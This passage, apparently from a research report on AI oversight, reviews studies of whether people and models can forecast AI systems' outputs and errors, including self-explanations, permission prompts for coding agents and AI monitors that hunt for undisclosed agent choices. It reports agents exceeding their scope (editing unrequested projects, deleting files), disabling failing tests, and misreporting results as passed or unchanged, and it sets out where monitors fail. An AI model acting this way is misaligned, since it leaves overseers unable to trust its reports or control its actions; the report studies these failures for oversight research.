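The other two classifiers show what the husky case depends on. Participants were lay people, and the researchers picked two plant families that nobody could tell apart by leaf shape. A participant who learned to forecast the plant classifier's output correctly 85% of the time had learned to sort leaves roughly as it did. That was useful, and it was the purpose of the exercise, but it gave her no way to know which leaves the classifier got wrong. Theorem 2 describes the same situation for hotel reviews.

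With the foxes, many participants probably knew some of the right answers, and the classifier was again wrong on half of the photographs. But none of the heatmaps helped people forecast it. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the classifier's evidence is but not what it is. If the heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, width or color. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the marked areas looked more alike in the two classes. Snow and grass look very different, so people could forecast the classifier once they knew which part of the photograph it used.

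Geng and colleagues found no gain on the foxes either, even with their own method. But people without explanations already forecast 86% of the outputs correctly, compared with 60% in the earlier study, so the two sets of photographs can't have been equally hard.

The husky result also depends on the balance of right and wrong outputs in the test. If 95% of the photographs had shown wolves on snow or huskies on grass, a participant who believed that the classifier recognized animals would have forecast 95% of its outputs correctly without suspecting a fault. A high forecasting score on an ordinary sample would be weak evidence of whether the farmer should trust his camera in summer.

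### One set of explanations, several uses

The most useful heatmaps also differed between the two tasks, with the Saliency method among the most useful for the leaves but among the least useful for the biased husky classifier. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of uses, including detecting faulty training data, which might lead an overseer to reject a model altogether.

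They trained a small neural network, called an agent, on the information a study participant would get, then tested it on new cases. Its accuracy indicates how much usable information an explanation contains for a particular task. In one task, the agent forecast a model's output. In another, it predicted whether the output would rise if one input feature increased. In a third, it judged whether a model had been trained on census records in which missing ages had been replaced with the average age, 38.

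For the last two tasks, the researchers also tested 20 people per explanation. Besides LIME and SHAP, the table includes GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and so serves as its own explanation. The agents' figures are for the largest amount of data they received.

| Explanation | Forecasting the output (agents) | Would the output rise? (agents) | Would the output rise? (people) | Faulty ages in the data? (agents) | Faulty ages in the data? (people) |
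|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 99.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 98.8% | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 88.7% | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The forecasting test alone would have shown almost no difference between LIME, SHAP and GAM. But only LIME helped with the question about a changed input, and SHAP and GAM were much better than LIME for finding the faulty ages. In these two tasks, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most.

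The way the explanations work accounts for some of this. SHAP's scores add up to the model's prediction, so a reader can add them to get the output. But a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. In the version of this task given to people, the model priced furniture. A table's length might have added to its price even though a longer table would be priced lower, because the price peaks at a certain length. The slope of LIME's linear model around that table directly shows whether a slightly longer table would be priced higher or lower.

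LIME's first place in forecasting also depended on showing the agents its own estimate of the output. This estimate was part of LIME's explanation of the input they were forecasting. With only LIME's feature weights, the agents scored 96.3%, below SHAP and GAM. Chen, Johnson and colleagues point out that Hase and Bansal's participants also forecast best with LIME, but those participants had to forecast new inputs without any explanation of them, so the two results measure different things.

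The comparison between tasks is imperfect because the furniture data were artificial while the other two tasks used census records, and GAM explained a different model from the one LIME and SHAP explained. Still, the gaps are too large to be due to chance, and two of the three tasks involve forecasting a model's output. An explanation can be nearly perfect for forecasting what a model will do with a given input and almost useless for forecasting what it will do when that input changes.

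People also had help discovering the faulty data. They had 15 practice questions and learned the right answers after every five, so someone who knew what a faulty model looked like had in effect taught them.

### Learning when the machine is wrong

An overseer can also learn to forecast an AI's errors directly, without forecasting its output. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study this in *Beyond Accuracy* using what they call an error boundary, which separates the inputs a system gets right from those it gets wrong. The error boundary is the function *z* in this report's notation.

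Their participants played a game set on an assembly line. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to class each object as defective, and the participant either accepted the recommendation or pressed a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. By the rule from the opening section, a participant should accept only when Marvin is more than 80% (16/20) likely to be right.

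The researchers made defects follow a random rule that workers were not supposed to learn, but workers could learn where Marvin failed, for example on every small circle. A worker who had learned this could play perfectly without knowing whether Marvin would call the next object defective, so she would fail a forward simulation test. She also didn't know which objects were defective, and didn't need to because she had the button.

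Workers learned gradually from the result of each decision. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first concluded that it failed only on small red ones and kept losing money on small blue ones. Then she learned to avoid the blue ones, made a mistake on a red one, and realized that color made no difference. She made most of her bad decisions in the first 45 rounds.

How well workers did depended on the shape of the errors:

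- They earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.
- They generally earned less when objects had more visible attributes, since there were more patterns to consider.
- When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never on others, workers still improved over time, though more slowly.
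- When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, workers hardly improved, and only about half of their choices were the best ones.

The payoffs may explain part of the last result. Outside the pattern, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its recommendation was worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there. A worker who put the failure rate at just over 20% instead of 15% would have expected to earn the most by pressing the button every time. Scattered errors made the pattern harder to see and less valuable to know.

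The results probably overstate how easily people learn such patterns. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game, then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers. This may also have removed people who tried but never found the pattern. Workers also learned the result of each decision immediately, whereas a doctor deciding whether to follow a program's advice about a patient may wait weeks for an outcome and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

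Such knowledge can also go out of date. In earlier experiments on the same platform, which Bansal and colleagues summarize, replacing an AI with a more accurate one could make the team perform worse if the new version failed on objects people had learned to trust the old one with.

### Teaching people where generative AI fails

Marvin's errors followed a formula that the researchers wrote. Generative AI's errors are less regular, and it fails at some things that people find easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such failures make people less willing to use it. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and forecast before each one whether it would succeed. It failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance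 to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as they had just seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids moved in the right direction but too little, although they must also have reflected people's doubts about their own skill at writing prompts. The tool's failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than its failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.161).

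Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage because they make a tool seem unpredictable. They now suggest that people may care more about how clear the pattern of errors is than about whether it resembles human error. The results with Marvin fit that idea, but this experiment didn't test it, because both error patterns were about equally clear. An average bid also doesn't show whether people bid less on the diagrams where the tool was likely to fail, as good deference would require.

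Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's weak spots had not made them more accurate when they worked with it. They first checked whether there were patterns to teach. They sorted 4,900 school math problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. Both models are now old, but the same check applies to any model.

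Automatic methods for finding these patterns gave mixed results, so earlier participants may have learned the wrong ones. In Stringham and colleagues' own user study, teaching helped people anticipate whether the model would get a question right, even though it had not improved the combined accuracy of people and model. One reason they give for the lack of improvement is that a person can know not to rely on the model and still be unable to solve the problem herself.

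The earlier attempt used multiple-choice questions with four options. Suppose a student knows nothing about the subject but has learned that a model gets only 40% of a certain kind of question right. To her, each of the other three answers has a 20% chance of being right, so the model's answer is still her best choice. Her forecast of its errors becomes useful if she can leave the question blank, look it up, or pass it to someone who knows the subject, as Marvin's overseers could by pressing a button.

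## Language models explaining their own answers

A person can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will write a few fluent sentences of reasons. These reasons may help her forecast its answers to similar questions and judge whether this answer is right, but researchers have mostly measured whether they help with forecasting.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, designed a counterfactual test for such explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation led the reader to predict the model's answer correctly, even though the explanation and that answer are both false.

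In the test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model writes several follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle. Human annotators read the original question, answer and explanation, then predict the model's answer to each follow-up or mark the follow-up as one the explanation doesn't settle. The researchers then ask the model the follow-ups and compare its answers with the predictions.

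Annotators disagreed about when an explanation shows how a model would answer another question. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks, since it would compare their lifespans, but others thought it did not. The researchers therefore told annotators to forecast an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, and to use common sense only for what the explanation left out. For example, if a model claims that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators should expect it to say that pigs can.

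The test measures precision and generality. Precision is the share of settled follow-ups on which the forecast matches the model's answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of settled follow-ups, so an explanation that settles more varied questions scores higher.

In one item, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim, people there rarely eat pork, and bacon is pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. To see how the measures work, suppose there were three follow-ups:

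- Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?
- Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?
- Is it hard to order a ham sandwich in Morocco?

If GPT-4 answered the last two as expected, precision would be 2/3. One way to measure similarity is to drop common words such as "is" and "in", then divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words across the two. The first two questions share three words out of six, for a similarity of 0.5. The other two pairs share only "hard", for similarities of 1/9 and 1/8. The average similarity is about 0.25, so generality is about 0.75.

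### Results from 2023

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would get 50%. Having the model write its reasons before its answer, as a chain of thought, made no clear difference compared with having it write them afterwards. When they made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can at least separate good explanations from very bad ones.

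People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had almost no relation to precision (a correlation of about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between raters). A plausible explanation, like the one about pork, can therefore give a false picture of the model.

Precision was also a poor guide to whether the model was right. In a second task, the models had to pick which of two replies to an online post people had preferred.

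| Task | Model's answers correct | Precision of its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| Preferred replies | 66.7% | 89.0% |

The models made more mistakes on the task where their explanations were more precise, so an overseer who trusted them more for their precision would have trusted them more on that task. The comparison is rough, because people did the forecasting on the first task and GPT-4 did it on the second. Chen, Zhong and colleagues did not test whether more precise explanations help with any practical use. They also collected no forecasts made without explanations, so their results don't show how much the explanations contributed to the forecasts.

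### Forecasts with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between forecasts made with and without the model's explanation. Twenty-eight student volunteers read a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, which was presented as a "robot's", and a follow-up question. They then forecast the robot's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw its explanation.

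With explanations, the share of correct forecasts rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct forecasts out of 700, which may be chance. Practice could also account for it, since the forecasts with explanations always came second. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct forecast.

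Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as the forecasters. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker one, GPT-3.5, by about 30 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. But the models could decline to forecast, which counted as a wrong forecast, whereas people had to guess. This inflates the gain. Take the weaker model's forecasts of GPT-4 on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, using explanations that GPT-4 wrote before answering:

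| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Made a forecast | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, when it made a forecast | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct, if coin tosses settled the rest | 69.3% | 85.0% |

The 33-point gain falls to about 16 when coin tosses replace the declined forecasts. It would be even smaller if the model had some idea of the answers to the questions it declined.

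Accuracy also depended on the type of follow-up question. Some follow-ups reversed a premise of the original, such as by asking whether uninsured people would still be more likely to decline a CT scan if scans were free for everyone. People forecast 36% of these correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. One participant complained that the explanation covered the case where all conditions were met, but the follow-up had changed a condition. On follow-ups that added facts to the original question, people scored 76% without explanations and 82% with them.

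### Reasons that teach the subject

An explanation can improve a forecast by describing the model or by describing the subject matter. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gives a way to separate these effects. In its main test, GPT-5-mini forecast the answers of three small open models to 1,204 follow-up questions about passages of text. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, over forecasts made without an explanation.

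| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A method that changes parts of the passage and records how the output changes identified the influential sentences and words. A whole sentence in a plain template helped far more than single words, and more than a smoother version reworded by a language model. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, whereas in Hong and Roth's test, reasons written before and after the answer helped about equally.

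The researchers then gave the forecaster one model's reasoning and asked it to forecast a different model's behavior. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the 24.0-point improvement for Llama itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* concludes that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

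For example, one follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the forecaster expected the model to answer 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the forecaster changed its forecast to "no answer", which was what the model gave. The new forecast was correct because the forecaster had learned the right answer from the reasoning and the model happened to give it.

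An explanation that teaches an overseer about the passage is useful, because she needs to know what is right. But her simulation score, which measures how well she predicts the model's answers, rises in the same way whether she has learned about the passage or about the model's habits. If the gain comes from the passage, her forecasts are likely to fail on questions the model gets wrong, because knowing the right answer doesn't help her predict a wrong one.

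### Explanations of unexpected behavior

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used harder material. The researchers ran models on real user conversations, picked out odd responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so with 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said the function returned 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30.

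Each experiment produced a claim, for others to forecast, that a particular edit would change the behavior. The claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less.

To test self-explanations, the researchers asked a model why it had behaved as it did. Five other models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then forecast the claims with and without its explanation. Explanations from the ordinary versions of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help the forecasters. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations drawn from their own investigations. Explanations from the trained models helped the weak forecasters but made the strong ones worse.

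Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Another of their tests supports this. Users described a personal dispute and said who they thought was at fault, and the model gave its verdict. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had swayed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it had made no difference. A forecaster learns almost nothing from a reason that the model gives about equally often whether or not it is true, and believing it can only worsen the predictions of a strong forecaster that already understands the conversation.

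Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model's access to its own workings helps it forecast its own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen's behavior, and Llama then forecast Qwen as well as Qwen forecast itself. The result was the same with the roles reversed. Earlier studies disagree about whether models have such inside knowledge, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their more varied material may need more training data before an advantage would show.

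These explanations also come only after someone has found an error, which an overseer may never do. Gemma was asked why it had given the range as 2 to 9 "when it should be 2 and 11", so the person asking already knew the answer was wrong. Knowing the cause of the error could still help her write the next prompt or decide which scripts to let Gemma explain without review.

Forecasting how a model's answer would change after an edit to its input can sometimes help detect an error, though. Renaming a function's parameters doesn't change what it returns. An overseer who knows this and forecasts that Gemma would give a different range after the renaming can conclude that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Similarly, GPT-4's claims about the BLT and the pork belly are inconsistent regardless of what people in Casablanca eat. The overseer still has to work out which answer is wrong, and needs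 to know enough about the task to see that the two should agree.

### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with a positive one from earlier in 2026, in which Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped to predict their behavior. Those models were explaining how they had classified rows of structured data. Karvonen and colleagues think the kind of task may account for the difference, which is plausible. If a model cites low income as its reason for rejecting a loan applicant, that reason carries over to the next case because every applicant has an income. Odd behavior often depends on an incidental detail of the prompt that the model doesn't mention. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, the reason it gave for picking *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was a big hit. It chose the show in all 30 responses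 when it came first in the list, and in 4 of 30 when it came last.

The benefit of an explanation also depends on how well the forecaster predicts without it. In Hong and Roth's test, the weaker model gained about twice as much from explanations as the stronger one, which forecast well without them. Many participants also did well without explanations when a follow-up nearly repeated the original question, because they expected the same answer. When Opus 4.8 judged Karvonen and colleagues' claims about Gemma from the conversation alone, it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one about 81% of the time. An explanation has to be very good to improve on that, and a wrong one can easily make the forecast worse.

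Differences in scoring make the results look further apart than they are. The precision measure leaves out every question that the explanation doesn't settle. Hong and Roth counted such questions as failures for model forecasters and required human forecasters to guess. A finding that explanations "help" could therefore mean that forecasters were right more often or that they were more willing to forecast.

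None of the studies measured whether people with explanations made better decisions about accepting the answers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the rise in confidence may be the more important result for deference. If confidence in their forecasts makes people trust the answers more, they will check fewer answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Replacing people with model forecasters

Language models are cheaper than volunteers, so researchers increasingly use them as forecasters, but they are an imperfect substitute. On the questions that Hong and Roth's volunteers answered, a model made the same yes-or-no forecast as the person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but the annotators' own agreement was low on the preference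 task.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem. Their model forecasters predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. A forecaster given only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's outputs and no explanations, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

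The test had equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a forecaster that matched every right output would also have to match 40% of the classifier's errors. The forecaster had no information about this classifier, so it probably matched those errors by making them itself, since a biography that misleads one model may well mislead another. Such a forecaster would be a poor overseer for the errors it predicted, because it would agree with them.

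The reverse happened with film reviews, where the forecasters gave the true label nearly every time, whatever information they received. They would have scored only about 0.5 on a balanced test, but as overseers who could see the classifier's outputs, they would have caught almost all of its errors.

Explanations made little difference to the scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against one. Forecasters averaged 0.712 with either explanation. Explicitly telling forecasters to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where forecasters couldn't simply solve the task themselves.

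Poché and colleagues therefore suspect that the forecasters mostly answer the question themselves, but acknowledge that their results don't rule out that the forecasters use the explanations. The researchers used models of up to 15 billion parameters without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might do better.

An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that a forecaster has to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1" and can't rely on knowing what a surgeon is. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation that just named the class, such as "surgeon" for a biography the classifier had labeled Class_0. From this the forecaster can learn what Class_0 means and classify the biographies itself, without learning anything about how the classifier decides. The useless explanation beat every real method they tried. They recommend including one like it in any such test,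 along with extra items that the classifier gets wrong, several different forecasters, and tasks that the forecasters can't easily solve on their own.

### Asking both questions

The film-review forecasters had task knowledge and scored badly. A simple case shows how far a simulation score can mislead in both directions.

Suppose an AI says whether two drugs are safe to take together, and it is right about 80 of 100 pairs. A pharmacist knows the right answer for every pair but nothing about the AI. When asked to predict the AI's answers, she gives the right answer each time, so 80% of her predictions are correct. A technician knows nothing about drugs and believes whatever the AI says, but he has studied it closely enough to predict all 100 of its answers.

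When they can see the AI's answers, the pharmacist catches all 20 errors and the technician catches none. A forecasting test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs is an even worse guide to who should check the AI's answers, because the technician still scores 100% while the pharmacist's score drops to 50%.

A tester can fix this by asking two questions about every pair before showing the AI's output: what is the right answer, and what will the AI say?

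| | Pharmacist | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts correct, AI right on 80 of 100 | 80% | 100% |
| Forecasts correct, AI right on 50 of 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Own answers correct, AI right on 80 of 100 | 100% | 80% |
| Own answers correct, AI right on 50 of 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Errors caught with outputs on view | All | None |

Like the mentor who answered by forecasting, the technician is right only as often as the AI is.

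It makes sense to ask participants what they think the right answer is before asking them to forecast the model's answer. In the apartment experiments, people who had just forecast the model's price may have stayed close to it when they set their own. To keep their measure clean, Hong and Roth told participants to leave their own opinions out of their forecasts, and gave "I think the correct answer is yes" as an example of an unhelpful reason. One more yes-or-no question per item would have recorded those opinions separately.

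Real overseers know only some of the answers, and the first question shows what they should do when they disagree with the AI. Suppose a pharmacist is right about 90% of pairs and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 100 pairs, she will disagree with the AI on 18 that it got wrong and 8 that it got right. The AI is right in only 31% of these disagreements, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should override it whenever they disagree.

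If she is right about only 70% of pairs, she will disagree with the AI on 14 pairs that it got wrong and 24 that it got right. The AI is then right in 63% of their disagreements, so she should let its answer stand. But if accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as overriding a right one, she should accept the AI's answer only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right, so here she should override it. None of these calculations uses her forecasts of the AI.

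Forecasts also matter for a standing permission, as they did with the office agent that deleted files. The first pharmacist couldn't say which pairs to exclude from the permission because she doesn't know where the AI will go wrong, and the technician couldn't because he thinks it never will. If they compared their answers, they would differ on the 20 pairs the AI gets wrong.

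## Software agents asking for permission

Software agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission before doing something risky. The overseer sees the proposed action, such as a command that deletes a folder, and has to judge what it will do. She may understand the command and still not know whether the folder holds the only copy of last month's test results.

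### What practitioners understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 practitioners to see how common those habits were. Of those surveyed, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to be doing. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

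People came to understand agents mostly by inspecting results. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed. "I only understand the output of what it's giving me", one interviewee said. Interviewees were less sure how an agent decides what to do, when it decides to ask, and where their data goes. One had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Inspecting results is a good way to find mistakes, but it happens too late to help someone decide whether to allow the action.

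All of this is self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers found through contacts and social media. The researchers did not test whether the participants could forecast an agent's next action or whether the requests they approved were safe.

### Judging a request by its features

Practitioners couldn't fully assess what an agent was about to do, so they judged its requests by features they could recognize. This finding comes from the survey's questions on permissions, which 107 people answered.

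| Feature of the request | Effect on permission | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads files | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Runs in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Has clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deletes files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Touches sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
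| Needs full control of the computer | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Most of these features indicate how much damage a mistake could do, which is the loss from wrongly accepting an action in the opening section's rule. Whether a request fits the task depends on what the overseer wants done. She can check all of these features even for an agent she has never used before.

Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the rate isn't alarming in itself, but approving nearly every request gives people little reason to keep reading them.

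Being able to forecast the requests can make this worse. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and "stopped caring". But 63.6% of respondents looked more closely at a request they didn't expect. Surprise is useful because it prompts scrutiny, but it depends on what the overseer compares the request with. Suppose an agent tends to switch off any test that its code fails. An overseer who has seen this ten times will expect the eleventh and may approve it without pausing. A newcomer who expects the agent to act like a careful colleague will be surprised and ask why, and so will oversee this request better despite being worse at forecasting the agent.

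### Plans and passing tests

An overseer who cannot follow every action may settle for evidence that is easier to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before an agent started, drafted plans with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, probably because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

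When reviewing an agent's work, many developers treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A plan is in effect the agent's forecast of its own behavior, so relying on it fails if the agent departs from it. It can also fail when the agent follows the plan exactly. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would write code for that one stop, but the program needed a setting for how long to stop. The developer would have predicted the code correctly from the plan and still had to replace it.

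Developers also took the agent's code to be correct if it passed tests, though several pointed out that this check is only as good as the tests. When the work involved something unfamiliar, some trusted the agent. One said of a code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Like Chen and colleagues' alien, this developer could have practiced forecasting how the agent would use the library without ever learning whether that use was right.

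### Choices that never came up for approval

A permission system requests approval for actions such as running a command or opening a file. An agent can make many of its most important choices, such as how to interpret a vague instruction, without triggering a request. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its access allowed.

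Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark to test whether an AI monitor can find such choices and point to the evidence. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a software project's instructions, 484 in all. The monitor compares the instructions with the finished code and has to find the choices that the instructions no longer settle. In one illustration, the missing rule says how to score unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of models.
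- In SilentSwap, they made five small changes to each project's code so that it no longer did what its instructions described. The project's existing tests still passed after every change.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and must identify the decision that the user should have had the chance to confirm.

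The table shows how well each monitor identified the missing requirements, the changes to the code and the disputed decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, Sun and colleagues first reorganized the session record, grouping each request with the agent's actions and replies and linking related activities.

| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace | FeedbackTrace, reorganized |
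|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 | 0.268 | 0.460 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 | 0.583 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 | 0.125 | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.690 | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.678 | 0.443 | 0.518 |

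In FeedbackTrace, a monitor gets 1 for naming the right decision, 0.5 for naming part of it and 0 otherwise. Its instructions stated that every session contained a disputed decision, which a real overseer wouldn't know. When Sun and colleagues mixed in sessions without one, monitors raised many false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that contained a disputed decision and 88% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 did much better with the reorganized record, flagging 54% and 16%. But if only one session in ten contained a disputed decision, about 73% of GLM-5.3's alarms would still be false.

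These scores probably understate what AI monitors can do, since the monitors ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. But FeedbackTrace is too easy in one respect, because it can include only decisions that a user eventually noticed.

Sun and colleagues examined the decisions that three of the monitors missed in FeedbackTrace. Each monitor missed 55 to 59, and in every case the record it had received contained the complete evidence. Averaged over the three monitors, the share of sessions in which they cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the original records to 42% for the longest. So even a monitor that can see everything the agent did, and therefore doesn't need to forecast anything, often fails to recognize which step matters.

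### Forecasting the step and missing the choice

A case study in Sun and colleagues' paper shows how a person could make the same mistake. An agent was comparing a new search method with saved results from an old one on 24 problems. When running the problems in parallel failed with a Windows error, it ran them one after another. A programmer watching could easily have forecast that step, since most programmers would do the same.

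But the substitute code drew the random numbers for all 24 problems from a single sequence, while the saved results had used a separate sequence for each problem. The agent reported that it had used the same configuration and seed, and the user had no reason to suspect that the comparison had changed. When the agent worked with a review tool that prompted it to check for such changes, it found the difference, fixed it and ran the method again. The new method's average score improved from 30.6 to 28.6 (lower is better). It still beat the old method, which scored 42.6, but the user could not have known beforehand that this conclusion would hold.

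A more detailed forecast wouldn't necessarily have helped. Someone who predicted the substitute code line by line would have scored perfectly on a forward simulation test. But to see the problem, she would also have had to remember how the earlier run produced its random numbers and know that a fair comparison depends on it. The choice mattered because of how that step related to an earlier one and to the purpose of the work, and a forecast of the next step doesn't include those relationships.

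In another case, an agent had to check that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed and the agent reported success, as an overseer might have forecast. But the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In the run with the review tool, the agent checked where the response came from and reported that the connection was still untested. Sun and colleagues ran each case only once with the tool and once without it, so the cases show how such choices go unnoticed but are weak evidence of how much the tool helps.

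### The diamond in the SmartVault

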